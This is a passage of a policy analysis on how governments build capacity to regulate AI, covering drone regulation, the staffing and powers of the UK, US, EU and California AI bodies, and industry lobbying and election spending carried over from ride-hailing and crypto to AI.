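In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested using drones as a deliberate rehearsal for AI regulation. They argued that governments lacked the money and engineers to regulate AI directly, and should instead set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on cost, while the government checked their results and could revoke their licences.

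Their trial case was the adversarial attack, a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network misread it. In one well-known example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Private regulators would test the software of commercial drones against such attacks, using some examples kept secret from the manufacturers. The government would judge each regulator by measures such as how often attacks succeeded on the drones it oversaw. A regulator that did well could apply to regulate other kinds of AI.

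The Boeing 737 MAX made Clark and Hadfield doubt that the FAA was the right agency to run this, and they suspected that a new body would do better. Two of the airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the FAA had left much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. Years earlier, auditors had found that one FAA inspector oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did certification work for the agency, and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

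No government appears to have tested licensed private examiners on drones. Part 108, which would let manufacturers declare that their own drones meet accepted standards, is closer to the system Clark and Hadfield wanted to replace. The idea of licensed private examiners has since reappeared in California's SB 813 and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which would apply it to AI instead. States may therefore try it first on frontier models, where mistakes could do the most harm.

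That is a loss, because a few years of supervising private testers of drone software would have taught some agency how to tell a good test of a neural network from a bad one, the skill that New York's new AI office most needs. The experience would only partly have prepared officials for high-stakes AI, since they can count successful attacks on drones but not catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Clark and Hadfield also warned that competition among regulators would fail if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI, which is nearly the case for frontier AI.

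### The case for the FAA

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most effective way to govern AI in a regulated sector is through the agency that already regulates it, using commercial aviation as its case. The drone record gives this argument some support. The FAA began with a near ban on commercial drones and in 2025 forecast a commercial fleet of more than a million. Federal accident investigators told GAO that only five of the 37 drone incidents they had investigated since 2006 were collisions with crewed aircraft. The FAA also tested pilots, built a register, automated its simplest decisions and turned some of its waivers into general rules.

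It is hard to know how much the regulator contributed to the low number of collisions. Small drones are light and mostly fly low, and FAA officials considered them low risk, so they didn't prioritize planned inspections. The FAA has also kept people watching nearly all the more ambitious flights. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means the agency has approved very few drones based on their software alone.

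The FAA has spent a decade on rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but that doesn't necessarily mean it lacks expertise, and its caution may have prevented accidents. Drones improved slowly enough for Part 107 to remain useful in the meantime. Frontier models, however, change within months, so an AI regulator working at the FAA's speed would be writing rules for systems that nobody used any more.

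Aviation's most useful model for AI regulators may be the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own near misses in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. Frontier AI laws mostly rely on companies to report, and an engineer who notices something odd has no equivalent place to report it. NASA added a form for drone operators in 2021, and a form for AI laboratories would be no harder to write. But the system was created for airliners, not drones, so its success would be little evidence of what the FAA learned from regulating drones.

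## Who staffs the new AI regulators

The case histories so far followed older agencies to see what they brought to AI. This section starts with the bodies that several governments now have to test advanced AI or enforce laws on it. If the earlier fights taught officials something useful, some of those officials, or at least their methods, should have turned up in these new bodies.

Outside New York, the main new AI regulators are the UK's AI Security Institute, a US testing center in the Commerce Department, the European Commission's AI Office, and the California offices that apply SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. The UK institute and the Commerce Department center are regulators only loosely, since they test models but can't force a company to hand one over or fix it.

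| | UK AI Security Institute | US testing center | EU AI Office | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | Probably no more than 30 to 45 technical employees, judging by its budget | More than 125 in 2025, with 140 planned | Shared among existing offices |
| Money | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026 | Roughly €46.5 million at the start | No dedicated fee |
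| Power to demand information | None | None | Documents, and access to models for testing | The reports that the law lists |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |

### A British laboratory inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, calls itself a research organisation and says its designers modelled it on a startup. It tests leading models before and after release, gives grants to outside researchers, and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

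The AI Security Institute advertised for a new director in June. Its *Director AISI* lists four requirements: experience running a complex organisation, a strong grasp of AI and its security risks or the ability to acquire one quickly, influence at senior levels, and a record of advising ministers. It does not list regulatory or enforcement experience, which is reasonable because the director has no rules to enforce.

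Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting strong technical staff into government for less than companies pay. But they say its early access to models depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the arrangement still suits a country where calls for regulation are growing.

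Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim head of the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce at the center of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

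Ilott left the institute but still works on AI for the British government, and he can tell the prime minister's officials what the institute knows. The usual staffing measures count his departure as a loss to the institute, but Britain has so far kept this knowledge better than the institute's changes of director suggest.

### The American center

The US center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory whose standards are mostly voluntary for companies.

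NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's official duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines, and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Staff must also help "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so they are unlikely to see themselves as training to be regulators.

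The center has nonetheless had considerable access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do without them.

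Funding is the center's obvious weakness. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a technology policy think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by including part of the loan, and estimates that the center would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version would cost. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget.

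IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing. The center also uses guest researchers and nonprofit collaborators, according to Executive Gov, so more people may work on its projects than it employs. But it had stopped recruiting by the end of September. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams and says none is hiring.

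Keeping a director has been harder still. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, lasted less than a week in April 2026, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running NIST, reports Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman had joined NIST only that month. Piper and Lewis found that agencies did worse the longer they went without a permanent head. They studied much larger agencies, but a unit of a few dozen people has fewer deputies to make up for a vacancy.

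In October the White House was planning to bring three of the center's senior officials closer to its decision-making, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could give the center more money and influence, while critics worry that officials might soften its findings to please the industry.

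The center's publishing has already suffered. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The halt may not have been complete, since NIST's page for the center still lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June, and the center is taking comments on NIST draft guidance until February 2027. But no law required the center to publish, so stopping it took no change in law. New York's financial regulator, by contrast, would still have a statute to apply if it lost a governor's support.

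### Brussels and Sacramento

The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024, has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission, working through the office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the AI Act as borrowing heavily from European product safety law, under which manufacturers show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with them.

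The EU reused an old regulatory tool for the AI Act, though it came from the regulation of products such as machinery and toys and fits AI imperfectly. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that AI agents have neither. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act and the AI Office handles general-purpose models, so it can be unclear who should step in when an agent is built on such a model. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

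The office has experienced enforcers nearby because it sits in the Commission department that applies the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025. That case concerned social media, but it involved the same kind of work: getting documents from a large American company and defending a penalty against its lawyers. Of the other three bodies, only California's attorney general has such colleagues in its own department.

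SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The law bars cities from adopting their own rules on how these companies manage catastrophic risk. California's cities lost authority over ride-hailing in a similar way.

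The legislature created no new agency to administer the law and charged developers no fee. Cal OES prepares for wildfires and earthquakes as well as cyberattacks. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

The California Attorney General's office is the only part of the four bodies with direct experience of an earlier technology fight. In 2020 it sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors, and won a preliminary injunction before voters exempted the companies that November. It is unclear whether any lawyers from that case now work on SB 53. If some do, California will have brought its ride-hailing experience to AI through a general law office, without a specialist AI body having to hire them, much as New York may have done with crypto.

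### A count of twelve people

This rough count of backgrounds covers everyone publicly named as a senior leader of the British or American body in 2026, plus the AI Office's first head. It excludes advisory boards, ministers and White House overseers. It includes nobody from California because SB 53 has no dedicated leader. Each person goes in the category that best describes their main work before joining, which sometimes takes judgement.

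- **Ride-hailing, scooter, drone or crypto regulation:** none.
- **Other regulators:** none, or one if Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's first head, belongs here. She came from the Commission's own work on AI policy.
- **AI companies:** three. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Burns was at OpenAI.
- **Universities:** two. Chris Summerfield, the British institute's research director, is an Oxford professor who also worked at DeepMind, and Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026).
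- **Other government work:** four, if Sioli counts here. Beaumont came from GCHQ, Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, and de Zoete had advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI.
- **Investment:** one, Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute.
- **Unclassified:** two, Burnikell and Andrew Kane, the American center's chief of staff in March.

None of the ten leaders classified came from the earlier fights. This makes it unlikely that those fights were a major source of leaders, but they could still have been a minor one. If a quarter of all such leaders had come from them, the chance of finding none among ten would be 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. If a tenth had, the chance would be about a third. The ten also aren't a random sample, because the same few officials often recommended or appointed one another.

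The largest gap in the evidence is on the staff below the leaders. The British institute describes its hundred or more technical employees as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". Its policy staff came from Downing Street, the national security community and companies. Nobody publishes a list of these employees and their previous jobs, so a lawyer who had spent three years at a financial regulator wouldn't show up in public records. One-line biographies of leaders also leave out early jobs.

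Job advertisements give some idea of the people missing from the count. For one technical post at the American center, NIST required at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, and at senior level that experience had to include leading technical projects. Experience examining crypto firms would not have met the requirement. In October the British AI Security Institute was looking for people in cyber, chemistry and biology, alignment and human influence, according to its recruitment page. One team wanted people interested in "agentic controls and forensics", the closest match on the list to an accident investigator's skills.

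People from the earlier waves do appear one level up, among the politicians and officials who oversee these bodies. They include Jay Clayton, the former SEC chairman, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who was invited to co-manage the American center in the spring, according to Reuters. In 2017, as a White House official, Kratsios helped launch the FAA's drone pilot programme, the predecessor of BEYOND. He promoted drones more than he regulated them, but he has watched a federal agency struggle to learn from a trial. He told a House hearing in January that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026).

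### What the work requires

IFP's account of how frontier models are tested shows why the recruiters want engineers. A team first builds tasks that stand in for a real danger, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It then tries different tools and instructions around the model, because the model's score depends heavily on them and a poor set-up makes a dangerous model look safe. Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, sometimes hundreds of pages long, to find out whether the model solved the task by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

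IFP expects a suite of tests to run for years before it needs major changes, so engineers could move to other work once they have built it. That seems optimistic given how fast models improve. If IFP is wrong, the center would need its most expensive people permanently.

| Skill | Nearest experience from the earlier fights |
|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Very little; the FAA collected trial data on drones but struggled to analyse it |
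| Security, such as stopping outsiders from hijacking an AI agent | Some, from reading financial firms' reports of cyberattacks |
| Chemistry and biology | None |
| Classified work, including models without safeguards | Little; crypto examiners keep commercial secrets |
| Registration, permits and fees | A great deal, in New York and in scooter cities |
| Getting data and incident reports from companies | A great deal, including how companies leave things out |
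| Investigations and penalties | A great deal, at the SEC and New York's financial regulator |
| Defending decisions in court | A great deal, with several defeats |

The two halves of the table hardly overlap. A good crypto examiner would need years of training to design a biological test, some of it in a subject the examiner may never have studied. Examiners and testers also handle secrets differently. A leaked balance sheet hurts one company, whereas a leaked method for getting weapons advice out of a model could help anyone who reads it. American testers must be US citizens, and some of the work takes place in classified settings.

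It may be easier to teach machine learning researchers regulatory work than to teach regulators machine learning. With a lawyer's help, a researcher could learn to draft a demand for documents in a few weeks. Recognizing when a company's answer is evasive takes longer to learn, and people mostly learn it from cases.

Hiring from AI companies also creates problems. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators who depend on the industry for knowledge may come to adopt its views, even if nobody acts improperly. The evidence he cites on officials who later join the industry is mixed. Companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office.

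These jobs are also short-term. The American post ran for up to four years without a new competition, and the British institute expects its director to stay for at least three, though it can't enforce that. If most technical staff leave on schedule, almost nobody who built the first tests will be there in the fifth year. These bodies would then face the same question David and Brachet asked about ambulance companies, which is how much of what leavers knew the remaining staff keep. Published software such as Inspect should help, because the tests remain after their designers leave, but it doesn't record why a tester distrusted a particular result.

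### Surveys of readiness

In 2022 the UK government commissioned a study of whether its existing regulators were ready for AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and found gaps in skills, coordination, leadership and money. Many regulators were at an early stage of preparing for AI, although they had already dealt with digital services for a decade. The study proposed a shared hub to train staff, pool experts and pass on lessons, so that each small regulator didn't have to find its own AI specialists.

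The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, with regulators of particular sectors who were worried about AI in insurance or medicine. These regulators were describing their own needs to researchers who were considering a new source of help. The study is therefore better evidence that regulators felt unprepared than of how unprepared they were.

In February 2024 the government gave existing regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills. A few months later the House of Commons science committee judged the sum clearly insufficient. The new British institute has no regulatory powers, but its annual budget is more than six times that sum.

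European authorities are still at the training stage. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, which long supervised radio frequencies, is working with UNESCO on an EU-funded project to prepare national AI supervisors. In the project's collection of expert papers, UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute argues that aviation and nuclear safety are of limited use as models for AI supervision, because engineers can specify an aircraft or a reactor but nobody can specify a learned system in the same way. He is more hopeful about financial and public health supervision, where officials got used to acting under uncertainty, and he proposes "evidence libraries" that record past failures and the responses to them. This proposal fits Stark's account of institutional amnesia, but it is not a research finding.

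None of this evidence is as strong as the record on drones, where outside auditors examined the FAA repeatedly over nearly a decade and counted its refusals, its inspectors and the reports it had not read. The new AI bodies are young, and most of what the public knows about their performance comes from the bodies themselves, their supporters or people who want them to have more funding. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide.

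### Irrelevant experience or missing experience

One could conclude from the staffing that the earlier fights were irrelevant. Britain built a respected testing body in about two years without visibly recruiting people who had worked on them. This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's work on prior knowledge, since the knowledge that helps people understand a new model was in AI laboratories and universities, where the testing body hired.

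That conclusion holds for testing, but it has little bearing on regulating, because the British and American bodies have not tried to regulate anyone. Employers don't advertise for skills a job doesn't use, so bodies without enforcement powers can be expected to lack enforcers, whether or not the enforcers' experience would be valuable.

The alternative view is that these bodies lack tools that older agencies have, such as the permit that gave California's DMV power over Cruise. If a developer gave the British institute a weaker version of a model than the one it planned to sell, the institute's engineers might well notice. They could then complain, publish their findings or tell a minister, but a developer that disliked this could stop sending models.

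However, companies may share more with testers who can't punish them. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA for that reason. But the FAA can still ground aircraft, and no agency in London or Washington has an equivalent power over frontier models. The best arrangement may be to keep the testers as they are and have an experienced enforcer work alongside them. The EU comes closest to this, with one office that handles both testing and fines, and veteran enforcers in the same department. But that office has fewer staff than Britain's institute and a much larger job.

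The order in which governments acquire legal powers and staff also matters. New York got its legal power over crypto firms years before it had most of the staff, while Britain has hired AI staff before giving them legal powers. Britain's order is probably better for a technology this difficult, since a parliament can grant powers within months but recruiting a hundred good testers takes years. Britain would still have to build enforcement skill after granting the powers.

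The United States may face this problem soon. Under any of the three main federal bills, the new regulator would sit in the Commerce Department alongside the testing center, and its first decision to block a model would probably be challenged in court. To defend it, officials would need test results that a judge could follow and a record showing that they had given the company a fair hearing. Most of the people in government who have assembled such records against technology companies work at the SEC, where attorneys have been declining in number and losing political support.

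## What companies and legislatures learned: lobbying and election records

Technology companies may come out of a dispute with more capacity than the agency that regulates them. Their lobbyists don't publish what they learn, but statutes, lobbying registers, campaign-finance filings and careers show which tactics they reused and how well those worked. There is fairly strong evidence that companies and their backers carried methods from ride-hailing and crypto to AI, where the methods have so far worked much less well.

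### How ride-hailing companies won the states

*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) traces what Uber and Lyft did after entering cities in six states. The companies recruited drivers and passengers quickly with bonuses and free rides, and sometimes paid drivers' fines. If a city proposed rules they disliked, they threatened to leave and used their apps to urge passengers to protest. Their lobbyists then asked the state legislature to take away cities' authority to regulate them. Two groups that campaign for workers published the report, and its tone is hostile, but it draws on lobbying records and on emails between officials and lobbyists.

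In 2016 Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. In Portland, Oregon, 16 Uber and Lyft representatives accounted for 30 percent of all lobbying of city officials in 2015. Uber also wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio. A city transport department can't match this, because it deals with one city and has many other duties.

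In Texas, the strategy left officials in 20 cities unable to use what they had learned about writing ride-hailing rules. Those cities adopted their rules between 2014 and 2016. Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers, its voters backed the city in a referendum, and both companies suspended service there. In May 2017 the legislature passed a statewide law that nullified all of these local rules, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*, and the companies returned.

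Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014. By August 2016, 34 states had one, according to *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017). Counts of states that preempt local rules differ because some laws cover only insurance and others limit cities only in part. Borkholder and colleagues found 41 states that had removed some or all local authority by January 2018. Later that year Racabi, a labour law professor at Cornell, counted 42. Illinois was an exception, since its law sets a minimum that cities may exceed. Racabi also found that 32 states addressed drivers' employment status, usually by treating them as independent contractors.

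Tobacco companies and the National Rifle Association used state laws to override cities long before ride-hailing companies did, and 43 states preempt most local gun rules. Ride-hailing companies won such laws faster. The results have also lasted. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' rights preemption in the U.S.* still lists Alaska's 2017 ban on local ride-hailing rules. Companies solved the problem of institutional memory by writing their gains into statutes, which stay in force after the lobbyists who drafted them leave.

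In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) describe how a newcomer successfully ignores rules that still bind its established competitors, and officials then write a second set of rules for it alongside the old ones. The paper calls this "challenger capture" because the challenger largely prevailed, whereas in the usual account of capture an established industry controls its regulator. It also describes Uber as a surrogate for passengers and drivers, who had little organised power of their own. Uber mobilised them when their wishes matched its own, while drivers' complaints about their working conditions went to the courts and mostly failed.

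This was what Peter May calls political learning. The companies learned to organise customers and choose the right legislature, and hardly any of that skill depended on cars.

### Why the same tactics failed in Germany

The companies' experience was less useful in countries with different institutions. In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) compared the United States, Germany and Sweden using interviews, documents and 631 newspaper articles. American cities and states decided separately, so Uber could play them against each other. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's cars in 2015, the company added a feature to its app that let users object to the city government by pressing a button.

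German taxi companies had national associations and went to court soon after Uber launched its low-cost service in 2014. A Frankfurt court banned the service nationwide in March 2015, before enough Germans had used it to form a constituency for it. In Sweden, the dispute was about tax. Taxi firms, unions and the tax authorities argued that drivers who didn't declare their income were cheating everyone who did. Sweden ended the low-cost service but changed its rules so that Uber could keep operating with licensed drivers.

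Newspaper articles show what journalists noticed, which may not be what decided the outcome. Still, Thelen's explanation is useful for AI because it separates a company's skill from the conditions that make the skill valuable. Uber's method required many competing governments and a public that saw itself as customers.

### What crypto added

Crypto firms had fewer devoted customers in any one city, and the decisions that mattered most to them were federal, so they turned to elections. Their main political vehicle, Fairshake, is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supported friendly candidates and attacked opponents in both parties. Crypto corporations put more than $170 million into the 2024 elections, according to *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a report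 from the consumer group Public Citizen. Fairshake's network spent more than $130 million.

Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a leading critic of the crypto industry, lost his seat in 2024. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, took credit almost immediately. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, tokens that companies tie to the dollar, and the House passed the Clarity Act, a bill on regulating crypto markets. President Trump also supported the industry, so it is hard to say how many of those votes the group's spending changed.

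Fairshake pointed to a 91 percent win rate in 2024 as evidence of what voters wanted. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such a figure means little because the committees spread modest sums across races that their candidates were always going to win. In 2026 Fairshake spent $154.5 million, and a spokesman claimed success in about 92 percent of its races. White, a long-standing critic of the industry who tracks its spending, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If each competitive race had been a coin toss, a committee with no influence would have won ten or more about 41 percent of the time.

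About half of the crypto industry's roughly $170 million backed losing candidates, including $58.6 million for three Republicans who lost competitive general elections. One of them lost to Brown, who returned to the Senate. White argues that much of the committees' power came from legislators' fear of them, which the results have weakened. Companies can therefore lose political capacity too, in this case because Brown, the industry's most prominent target, won despite a second campaign against him.

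### Leading the Future

Investors and technology executives brought the crypto model to AI in August 2025, when they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network, with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of Fairshake's top donors in 2024, gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

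Citation Needed, White's newsletter, describes the Leading the Future network as explicitly modelled on Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Fairshake, runs it with Zac Moffatt, a former digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. The network has a separate arm for each party. Its Republican arm spent about $372,000 before a Texas primary on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination.

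Federal filings show only part of the money. Leading the Future said in April that its groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Claypool found $75.1 million in federal records for the main committee. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Meta was separately spending $65 million through committees for state elections, which federal filings don't cover.

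The industry's network, Leading the Future, soon faced a rival in Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Like Leading the Future, Public First has an arm for each party. The two fought hardest in June's Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Assemblymember Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

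Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say it had punished Bores for writing a frontier AI law, though it didn't replace him with a friendlier candidate. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI took Leading the Future's silence after the result as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is not neutral, but the result doesn't suggest that voters punished support for AI regulation.

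Leading the Future was more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that, as of late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The group's largest expense in a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI committees on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics wasn't working.

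Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded after the election that pro-safety groups had done well and industry groups badly. That is probably right about the general election, although Public First lost its most expensive race. The outcome is weak evidence that either network had much influence, because Democrats won both chambers by wide margins and would have beaten many of these Republicans anyway.

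The more important change was in the public. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. Uber could threaten to withdraw a popular service, but a frontier safety law doesn't threaten anyone's chatbot, and the AI dispute that voters know best is about electricity bills and land near their homes. They took part more as neighbours of the industry than as its customers, much as Swedes took part in the Uber dispute as taxpayers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also links several important results to opposition to data centres.

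### Preemption moves to Washington

Ride-hailing companies sought state preemption by arguing that a "patchwork" of city rules was unworkable, and AI companies now make the same argument for federal preemption of state rules. The argument has some merit in both cases, and probably more for AI, since a developer releases one model for the whole country. But federal preemption is harder to get. Uber could lose in one statehouse and win in the next, while AI companies need Congress, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

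The first serious attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on them from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried again with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider federal standards that would displace state ones.

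Congress can preempt a state law, as can an agency to which Congress has given that power, but a president can't cancel one by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, has opposed every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts have yet to decide how far the Justice Department can get with other arguments, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a dispute over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

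The order also gave the White House a way to pressure state legislators. Early in 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused, criticised AI money in his campaign, and won a seat in the state senate.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI. The draft was a better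 offer than the one in 2025 because it traded state powers for federal ones, and that trade may well be proposed again.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law barring state rules on frontier AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterms but think the new Congress could adopt a federal standard.

| Tactic | Ride-hailing | Cryptocurrency | AI |
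|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise users | Messages and buttons in the app | Stand With Crypto, a campaign group that Coinbase started | Little sign of it so far |
| Move the decision to a higher government | 42 states overrode cities by 2018 | A federal bill that stalled in the Senate | An executive order and bills in Congress, but no statute |
| Spend on votes | About $200 million on California's 2020 ballot measure | More than $130 million by Fairshake in 2024 and $154.5 million in 2026 | $79 million on congressional races in 2026, from both sides |

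### Careers that span the waves

Several people and firms worked on more than one of these disputes. Chris Lehane ran policy at Airbnb during its fights with cities over short-term rentals, then worked for a crypto investment firm and joined Coinbase's board. He now runs global affairs at OpenAI. Claypool cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he and Brockman were involved in starting Leading the Future. David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, joined Uber in 2014 and later advised the crypto exchange Binance. David Sacks held a White House post that covered AI and crypto.

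Andreessen Horowitz invested in Lyft, the scooter company Lime, the drone maker Skydio, Coinbase and OpenAI. No American agency regulated all of ride-hailing, scooters, drones and cryptocurrency, so none could have followed the whole sequence as the firm did.

These examples show that people can carry experience from one technology fight to another, but not how much they carried or whether it was decisive. The list also includes only prominent people, leaving out lobbyists who worked on scooters and then moved to, say, health care. Lehane and Plouffe learned their trade in presidential politics before Uber existed, so some of the experience they brought to technology companies predates these disputes.

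Vlasto's case is the strongest because he runs the crypto and AI networks at the same time, so he has no time between them to forget what he learned. A public official could hardly do the same. After writing a drone rule, an official usually waits for the FAA's next drone problem, while a political strategist can sell the same skill to another industry within weeks.

People on the other side have also moved between disputes. Years before it took up state AI laws, EPIC sued the FAA for failing to write privacy rules for drones, and lost. In August 2024, Public Citizen warned that crypto's spending was likely to set a precedent for other corporations (Public Citizen, 2024), and two years later Claypool was documenting corporations that had copied it. The group was right about the tactic, but that did not stop it.

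### What legislators learned

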